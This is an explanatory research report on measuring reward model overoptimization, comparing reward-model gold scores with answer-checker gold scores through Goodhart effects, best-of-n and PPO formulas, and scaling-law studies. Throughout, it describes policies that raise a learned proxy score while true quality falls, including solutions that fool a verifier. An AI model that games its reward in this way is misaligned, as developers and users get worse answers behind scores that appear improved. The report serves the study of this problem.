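# Exact Gold and Synthetic Gold: Two Ways of Measuring Reward Model Overoptimization

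## How overoptimization of a reward model is measured

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model's responses, in training or use, keep gaining on a learned score while their actual quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains why developers take this risk. They would like to optimize helpfulness or factual accuracy directly, but people have to check these by hand, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgments and optimize the predictions instead.

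Measuring overoptimization requires two scores. The proxy is the score that the experimenter optimizes, usually the output of a reward model. The gold is a separate score that stands for true quality and is not optimized directly. The experimenter optimizes the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) further and further against the proxy, records both scores along the way, and looks for a turnover, the point where the gold score stops rising and starts to fall.

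Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, measured by the same metric. An overoptimized policy improves its proxy score on both old and new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what its developers wanted.

Measuring a single overoptimization curve against human judgment takes a great many judgments, so researchers use substitutes as the gold. One design uses a larger reward model, or a language model acting as judge, which this report calls synthetic gold. The other uses only tasks where a program can decide whether a response is correct, by checking a final answer or running tests, which this report calls exact gold. Despite the name, the checker in an exact gold design can still make mistakes.

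### Reward models and pairwise comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. In one sample post, a 20-year-old man says he is nervous about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach with a girl the next day, and asks for tips on what to bring and do. A summary can leave out the cycling, the nerves, or the fact that this is a first date, and there is no single right answer to compare it with. The researchers therefore showed paid labelers two summaries of the same post and asked them to pick the better one. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of a sample of these comparisons.

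A reward model turns these choices into a number for each response. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

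Equal scores give A an even chance of winning the comparison, a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(preferred over rejected), averaged over all the pairs. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score.

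The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a raw score of 3 means nothing by itself, and experimenters usually shift the scores so that the initial policy's average is zero. The lack of a fixed zero also matters when a reward model is used in place of a right-or-wrong verdict, as discussed below.

### Two ways of applying pressure

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it does not change the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 10, the policy writes ten summaries of the beach post and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Increasing n increases the optimization pressure, because a larger batch contains more extreme proxy scores.

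Policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's parameters makes responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. Thousands of small updates follow one another. The usual algorithm in this literature is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Stiennon and colleagues did not feed PPO the bare proxy score. Their reward was

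R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the policy it started from, and β a number that the experimenter chooses. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for responses that have become much more probable than they were at the start. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

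### How far the policy has moved

Overoptimization curves usually have the same quantity on the horizontal axis that the penalty is based on, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy π from the initial policy π₀. This is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses y that π produces, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If every response π produced were e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under π as under π₀, the divergence would be one nat. A policy that keeps only the responses in some subset, which has probability p under the initial policy, has a divergence of −log p, so keeping only the best tenth of all responses gives 2.30 nats.

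Best-of-10 costs less, because the best of ten draws lands in the top tenth only about 65% of the time. The exact figure follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction that score lower than the selected one. For a single random draw u is uniform. For the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since log u then averages −1/n, the result is

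KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 nats at n = 10, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Its derivation assumes that no two responses tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) covers cases where the formula overstates the true divergence. Many plots instead use d, the square root of the divergence, which is 1.18, 2.43 and 3.16 at the same values of n.

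Because divergence grows only logarithmically with n, best-of-n is a weak optimizer for the computation it uses. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times the computation and adds about four nats. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need those 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far. No formula links the number of training updates to a policy's divergence, so experimenters estimate it from sampled responses at each checkpoint, along with the average proxy and gold scores.

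### One pool of samples for every n

A best-of-n curve might seem to call for a fresh experiment at each n. It does not. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on question answering with a web browser, set out the standard shortcut in an appendix to *WebGPT*. Draw one large pool of N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy score, from worst (position 1) to best (position N). For any n up to N, imagine every possible subset of n responses from the pool. The response at position i wins in exactly those subsets whose other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate of the gold score under best-of-n is

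the sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (gold score of the response at position i).

Suppose a pool contains five solutions to an arithmetic problem, with gold score 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From the lowest proxy score to the highest, they are wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong. A random pick is right 40% of the time. For n = 2, the five positions get weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate rises to 50%. It falls to 40% for n = 3, 20% for n = 4, and zero for n = 5, where the top-ranked solution is always selected and is wrong. The average proxy score of the selected solution increases at every step, so this example shows overoptimization, with the gold score rising and then falling as the proxy score keeps rising.

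The estimator is unbiased and needs only one gold score per response. Different reward models can also rank the same pool, so differences between their curves do not come from chance differences in sampling. But the estimate for each prompt becomes less precise as n approaches N, because it depends on only the few top-ranked responses. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, but it cannot provide direct evidence about values of n larger than N, such as best-of-1,000 from a pool of 256 solutions.

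### The procedure with synthetic gold

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design in which a large reward model replaces the human labelers. The paper used many kinds of instructions as prompts. The steps below use the beach post instead.

1. The initial policy writes two summaries of the post, and pairs of summaries for thousands of other posts.
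2. The gold reward model scores both members of each pair, and the experimenter records the higher-scoring one as preferred. No person reads them.
3. The experimenter trains a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these recorded preferences.
4. Best-of-n or PPO pushes up the proxy score.
5. The gold reward model scores the summaries that result, and the experimenter plots both scores against the divergence.

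Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt this procedure with publicly available models and a public set of instructions. Their gold was a reward model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 46,000 prompts. They made the proxies smaller than the gold to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complicated for the reward model to capture in full. In some runs they also reversed a random quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They took best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time.

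In an older arrangement, described by Lambert, the AI company Anthropic divided its human preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized a policy against the first model and scored the policy with both. Both models learned from people, and neither labeled data for the other. *WebGPT* similarly used a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the data. This model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but *WebGPT* expected it to become too optimistic at large n, because enough selection against the first model would eventually overoptimize the validation model as well.

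### The procedure with exact gold

The running example for exact gold is a problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? Beth bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

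A program can mark such a problem by extracting the final answer from the response and comparing it with the known value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as simple but brittle, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison. For programming problems, the program instead runs the candidate code on a set of tests. Cobbe and colleagues used the answer checker as follows.

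1. A language model, after some training on worked solutions, writes 100 solutions to each training problem.
2. The checker labels each solution by its final answer alone: 6 is correct for Beth's cookies, anything else is wrong.
3. The experimenters train a second model, which they call a verifier, to predict these labels. The verifier is the proxy.
4. For a new problem the first model writes many solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score is returned: best-of-n.
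5. The checker marks that solution, and the share of problems with a correct answer is the gold score.

The verifier learns from single solutions labeled correct or incorrect, unlike a Bradley-Terry model, which learns from pairs. It outputs a probability of correctness after every token (the word or word fragment that a language model writes at one step). Lambert notes that an experimenter could just as well train an ordinary reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

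Recent work with exact gold often skips the first three steps and tests existing reward models. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Four existing reward models scored these answers, and the gold score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This gave a best-of-n curve covering every n up to 256. The paper also used a public collection of 32 responses per prompt from four policies, which adds tasks such as code generation and following checkable instructions.

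### What differs besides the gold

The experiments in the two designs differ in several ways besides the gold, so a disagreement between their curves may not be due to the gold.

| | Coste and colleagues | Cobbe and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended instructions | School arithmetic | Arithmetic, harder mathematics, code and other checkable tasks |
| Source of the proxy's training labels | The gold reward model | The answer checker | Data from outside the experiment |
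| Method of optimization | Best-of-n and PPO | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |
| What scores the result | The gold reward model | The answer checker | Checks of correctness |
| Gold score of one response | Any real number | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The type of score affects the shape a curve can take. An average of zeros and ones stays between 0 and 1, and selection cannot change the result on a problem where every answer in the pool is right or every answer is wrong. A reward model's score has no such limits, so a summary can always score a little better or much worse, and the average can fall far below its starting point. The task also matters, because many different summaries of the beach post could be good, while Beth's problem has one correct answer and many ways to reach it.

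The most important difference is probably how the proxy was trained. Coste and colleagues used gold-trained proxies, whose training labels came from the same gold that later scored the result. Cobbe and colleagues did too, although their gold was a checker, so gold-trained proxies are not limited to synthetic gold. Gui and colleagues also used a checker, but with off-the-shelf proxies, which had already been trained on other data.

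The two kinds of proxy go wrong in different ways. Write g for the gold, h for the standard behind the proxy's training labels, and r for the proxy, with all three on a common scale. The proxy's error splits into two parts:

r − g = (r − h) + (h − g).

The first part is imperfect learning, caused by too few labels, too small a model, or responses unlike any in the training data. The second is a difference in target. A gold-trained proxy has only the first kind of error, because h and g are the same. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random makes them noisier, but the better response still wins three out of four comparisons, so the target stays the same.

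An off-the-shelf proxy can contain both parts. One solution to Beth's problem might be a bare line of arithmetic that ends in the correct answer, 6. Another might be friendly and well laid out but leave out the four batches and end in 1.5. Someone who compares them without checking the arithmetic might prefer the second. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would have r = h but would still mislead anyone who used it to pick correct answers, and more data of the same kind would not help.

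Some evidence suggests that the gap in targets is large for mathematics. *Cooper* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with reward models, tested three off-the-shelf preference models of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on judging mathematical answers without a reference solution. They were right 47% to 53% of the time, against 80% for a rule-based checker. Because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, testing these models on right-or-wrong verdicts may understate how well they rank several answers to the same problem, which is all that best-of-n requires. The result is consistent with the models having learned something other than correctness, but poor learning could also explain it.

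Because of this gap, a falling gold score means different things in the two designs. With a gold-trained proxy, it means that optimization has reached responses on which the proxy learned the gold reward poorly, and a larger proxy or more labels should postpone the fall. With an off-the-shelf proxy, the fall may have nothing to do with how well the proxy learned. The gold-trained design is easier to interpret but narrower in scope. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. That mismatch is present in deployment, since human labels never quite match human intentions.

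Whether the choice of gold matters then depends on three questions. Does the gold score rise, peak and decline under both designs, or does it only level off in one of them? Does it depend on KL divergence in the same way, so that a distance that is safe under one design is also safe under the other? And do both designs give the same ranking of mitigation methods, which are changes to the proxy, the training objective or the selection rule intended to reduce overoptimization?

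## The case for a large reward model as the gold standard

Researchers who use a reward model as gold usually begin with how many human labels they would otherwise need. Gao and colleagues point out that it takes many labels to estimate how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's, that the differences are often small, and that fitting a curve takes measurements at many points. Suppose people compare summaries from an optimized policy with summaries from the initial one, and prefer the optimized policy's summary 52% of the time. An experimenter would need about 2,500 comparisons for that two-point margin over 50% to be twice its standard error. Twenty points on one curve would then take 50,000 comparisons, and a study of ten proxies would take half a million.

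A reward model replaces those comparisons with computation, and its scores are easier to work with. It gives the same response the same score every time, while even the researchers in the summarization study often disagreed with one another. Its scores are graded, so if two summaries of the beach post both omit that this is a first date, but only one mentions the bike ride, that one can score slightly higher. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the measurement later.

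The design also covers tasks that no program can check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses preference reward models as the main training reward for open-ended tasks because programs can't check them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a learned gold with 32 billion parameters to study creative writing. Such tasks make up much of what people ask for. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and at least 59% had neither a coding nor a mathematics tag. Supporters can add that a developer who has an answer checker can train against it directly and may not need a learned proxy, and that overoptimization of reward models therefore matters most on the tasks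 that exact gold leaves out.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used the same setting as InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, with a broad mix of written requests as prompts. Their policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. Their proxies had the same architecture and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they barely beat chance and didn't fit the trend.

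The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of them and held out the other 10,000 to measure how well each proxy had learned. They always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the scores were close. They also tried drawing the labels at random, so that the lower-scoring response was sometimes marked as preferred, but this gave noisier results.

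These labels don't record which preferences were close calls, so a proxy's predicted probabilities are miscalibrated. After the experiments, the researchers rescaled each proxy's scores to fit a validation set of labels that did reflect the gold model's confidence. They also shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is a gain of one standard deviation. This rescaling cannot change which response best-of-n selects, and they thought it unlikely to matter for PPO.

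One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 returned a remark about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Gold scores on a single prompt can fluctuate like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", although few people would rank them that way.

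### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the gold scores under best-of-n and another to those under reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the average gold score relative to the initial policy, the formulas are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b (α and β in the original) are positive numbers fitted separately for each method, and they can change with the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. In both formulas, a raises the gold score, and b determines how soon the score starts to fall and how steeply.

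For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero when a − b·d = 0, or d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero at the peak, where d = exp(a/b − 1), and the peak's height is b times the distance there. The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak's distance and e² ≈ 7.4 times its KL divergence.

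Dividing each curve by its own peak removes both coefficients and leaves one fixed shape per method:

| KL divergence relative to the peak's | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

If the formulas hold, stopping too early loses little of the available gain. A developer who stops at a quarter of the peak's divergence still gets at least three-quarters of it. Continuing to four times the peak's divergence loses the whole gain under best-of-n and about two-fifths of it under reinforcement learning.

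Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this but made the extrapolations substantially worse. A power law, d(a − b·dᶜ), also has a finite starting slope, but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small c, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

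### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when their data went up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the curve they had already fitted predicted the new results accurately. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because they could not have shaped the formula to suit results they had not yet seen.

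The extension is smaller when measured in d, the variable the formula uses, because sixty times as many samples raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they do not claim to have predicted the rest in advance, so the evidence for the logarithmic formula is weaker.

The test needed tens of thousands of scored responses for each prompt, more than people could have labeled at a reasonable cost.

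### What moves the curve

With a larger proxy, the gold score peaks later and higher. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for all sizes and only b changed. Since log d is zero at d = 1, the formula then gives every proxy the same gold score after one nat, and the scores separate only beyond that point. Regularities like these let an experimenter predict a proxy's peak gold score from measurements at other sizes.

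The amount of training data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 on held-out pairs. Averaged over proxy sizes, training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to only 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the proxies needed more examples, not just more training steps. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI. Above the threshold, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no simple pattern.

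The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses faster. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n only picks from responses that the initial policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to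 match best-of-n's gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, though it works well within one method. A policy can change its responses in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score.

They also varied the KL penalty, which was zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in its gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows how fast the divergence grows, even without the penalty.

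### What the two coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones.

A regressional effect comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If a response scores x points above average on the proxy, its expected gold score is above average by

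x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score is real and the other half is noise favored by selection. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so noise of this kind cannot produce a turnover.

An extremal effect occurs when the proxy is accurate on ordinary responses and wrong on unusual ones. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the optimized policy writes answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think that effects like this cause most of the fall in gold scores and therefore most of b. If so, b decreases with larger proxies because they are more robust on unusual responses. Gao and colleagues connect a with regressional effects. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to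 d, so the gap between the proxy's slope and a measures how much of the optimization went into selecting noise.

Causal effects would look much the same as regressional ones in these curves. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but choosing an answer for its length does not make it more informative. An adversarial effect would require a policy that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

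This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall, so the fall alone does not show that extremal effects are responsible. The reinforcement learning formula also does not separate the two effects cleanly, because the value of a depends on the unit in which d is measured. Changing the unit shifts log d by a constant, and that constant times b is absorbed into a.

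The formula does lead to a specific forecast about retraining. Suppose developers collect fresh labels and train a new proxy k times, cover a distance of d/k in each round, and find the same a and b every time. If the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining adds b·d·log k to the gold reward but does not recover any reward lost through a. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it experimentally, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

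### How much the training data can buy

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues studied the question again with the same design and newer, publicly available models. Their gold standard was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, so the test alone required over a million gold scores.

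They also supplied a theoretical reason for the early part of the curve. Suppose the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the initial policy chooses without any knowledge of them. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of any policy with KL divergence K:

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2, for every t > 0.

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. So even a policy optimized perfectly against the gold scores could gain at most σ√(2K), which is proportional to d = √K. The best-of-n formula is also roughly proportional to d when d is small.

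The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the most a policy can gain from them is about what the best of 2pM random draws would give. Together the limits are

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond a certain divergence, then, the comparisons cannot support any further gain. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the developer misses possible improvements, and if it grows faster, the policy may overoptimize the proxy.

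The experiments agreed with the predicted effect of data. For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The returns to data are therefore very low, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern persisted when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. But log M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, too close to 99.2% to tell which form is right, and the evidence for the square root came only from the larger proxies.

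Some features of the study limit how widely its rule applies. The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered just two prompts, and the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied ones. They optimized with best-of-n and by reweighting the same pool of responses, without training a policy. The gold scores on the four prompts they examined were skewed rather than normally distributed. The theory gives an upper bound on the gold score but not the rate at which the score falls after its peak, so it explains *a* in the original formulas better than *b*.

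### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied the reinforcement learning formula to direct alignment algorithms, which have no separate proxy because they train the policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the Bradley-Terry formula, replaces the reward r(x, y) with β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the recorded preferences. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

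The researchers trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs from the Reddit summarization data. They used DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 served as the gold judge. It compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order, and the policy's win rate was its gold score.

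For all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies with the loosest KL limits did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policies overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which leaves too much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, compared twice, and each was preferred once. Any policy that treats the two alike satisfies the DPO objective, including one that splits its responses evenly between them and one that always writes a third response nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, so the policy has plenty of room to drift toward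 untested ones.

The logarithmic formula in d fit the win rate with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The results support a win rate that rises and then falls, with a curve best described in terms of d, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

Its gold standard also has a different role than in the 2022 experiment. People supplied the preferences used to train the policies, and GPT-4 scored only the results, so a falling win rate could also reflect differences between the labelers' preferences and GPT-4's scoring.

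### Public reward models as gold

The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model used in 2022 was OpenAI's own, but by 2026 an experimenter could download one of similar size. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes two such models, each with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, and ArmoRM was trained on absolute ratings for several criteria.

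Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relabeled the Reddit summarization data with the Skywork model and scored the results with the same model, because human preferences are noisy and the model allowed consistent evaluation. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared proxy rewards with a ground truth reward to find which proxy errors harm training. They argue that some errors are harmless and others help, for example when a low proxy score steers the policy away from mediocre responses. Sorting errors this way requires a score for each response, which a gold reward model can supply, unlike a human choice between two responses.

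Using a model as the gold also lets experimenters choose how good the proxy is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a training method with three proxies that agreed with the gold on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of 5,000 pairs. The middle proxy was fine-tuned on the gold's labels, and the other two were existing models used without that step. The range matters because a mitigation method can look useless when the proxy is too weak to give any method enough signal, or so nearly perfect that there is almost nothing to correct. Some of the 95.2% agreement could reflect errors that the proxy and the gold share.

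Best-of-n against a public gold has also become a routine test for new reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter gold, 1,000 prompts and n up to 405 (5 nats). Of the three proxies compared, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses received the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025) ran a similar test with a 27-billion-parameter gold and 300 prompts. Gao and colleagues had presented their gold as a stand-in for human labelers and listed validating that substitution as future work, but *APLOT* treats the average gold score as a measure of the responses' true quality.

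## The case for answer checkers and test execution as the gold standard

The only correct answer to the problem about Beth's cookies is 6, so an answer checker can score responses against it without anyone having to test whether the score stands for true quality. A reward model can serve as gold only if its scores track human judgment, which someone has to test.

The checker also has no training data, so it cannot have learned the same mistakes as the proxy. A gold reward model can share those mistakes. If it and the proxy both score long summaries too highly, a policy can raise both scores by padding its summaries, and the experimenter will record an improvement that a reader wouldn't see. Length and a friendly tone earn no credit from a program that compares a final answer with a stored value. When the checker rejects a response that the proxy scored highly, the proxy is most likely wrong,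 although checkers also make mistakes.

Marking also takes very little compute. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 responses to each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 problems from MATH, a harder collection, for a total of 2.56 million marked responses per policy tested. In Aouad and colleagues' test, each gold score took a pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. Generating the responses takes the same compute in both designs, but marking them with a checker adds almost none.

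Answer checkers and test execution report the percentage of correct answers, which is easy to interpret. A fall from 50% to 40% means ten fewer correct answers per hundred problems. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation of another model's output, so it's hard to say whether a fall of 0.2 matters.

Right-or-wrong marks also show how well a perfect proxy would have done. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of n responses is correct. If a pool of N responses to a problem contains c correct ones, a random subset of n misses them all with probability C(N − c, n) / C(N, n), so

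coverage at n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n),

averaged over the problems. Take the earlier pool of five solutions, ranked by the proxy as wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong. It has c = 2, and its coverage is 40% at n = 1, 70% at n = 2, 90% at n = 3 and 100% from n = 4 on. Best-of-n with the proxy peaked at 50% and fell to zero. The correct answers were in the pool all along, and the whole shortfall comes from the proxy's ranking.

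Brown and colleagues found a shortfall of this kind on MATH. With responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at n = 100 to 98.44% at n = 10,000. They tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote, by best-of-n with the reward model ArmoRM, and by a vote weighted with ArmoRM's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of about one problem out of 128. ArmoRM, mentioned earlier as a possible synthetic gold, was therefore not much help as a proxy for correct mathematics beyond about 100 samples.

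Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the expected answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so lucky guesses that no proxy could recognize don't seem to be the problem. But ArmoRM is an off-the-shelf proxy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it learned poorly or was trained toward a different target.

### Turnovers with proxies that learned from the checker

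Cobbe and colleagues reported a turnover with exact gold in 2021, a year before Gao and colleagues' paper. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems improved as they ranked more solutions, up to 400 per problem (5.0 nats), and then started to fall. They suggested that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", but they reported no separate test of this.

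"Adversarial" has a weaker sense here than in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The model that wrote the solutions had no access to the verifier's scores and did not change in response to them. It happened to produce some wrong solutions that scored very highly, and a larger sample contained more of them. This is closer to an extremal effect in the taxonomy.

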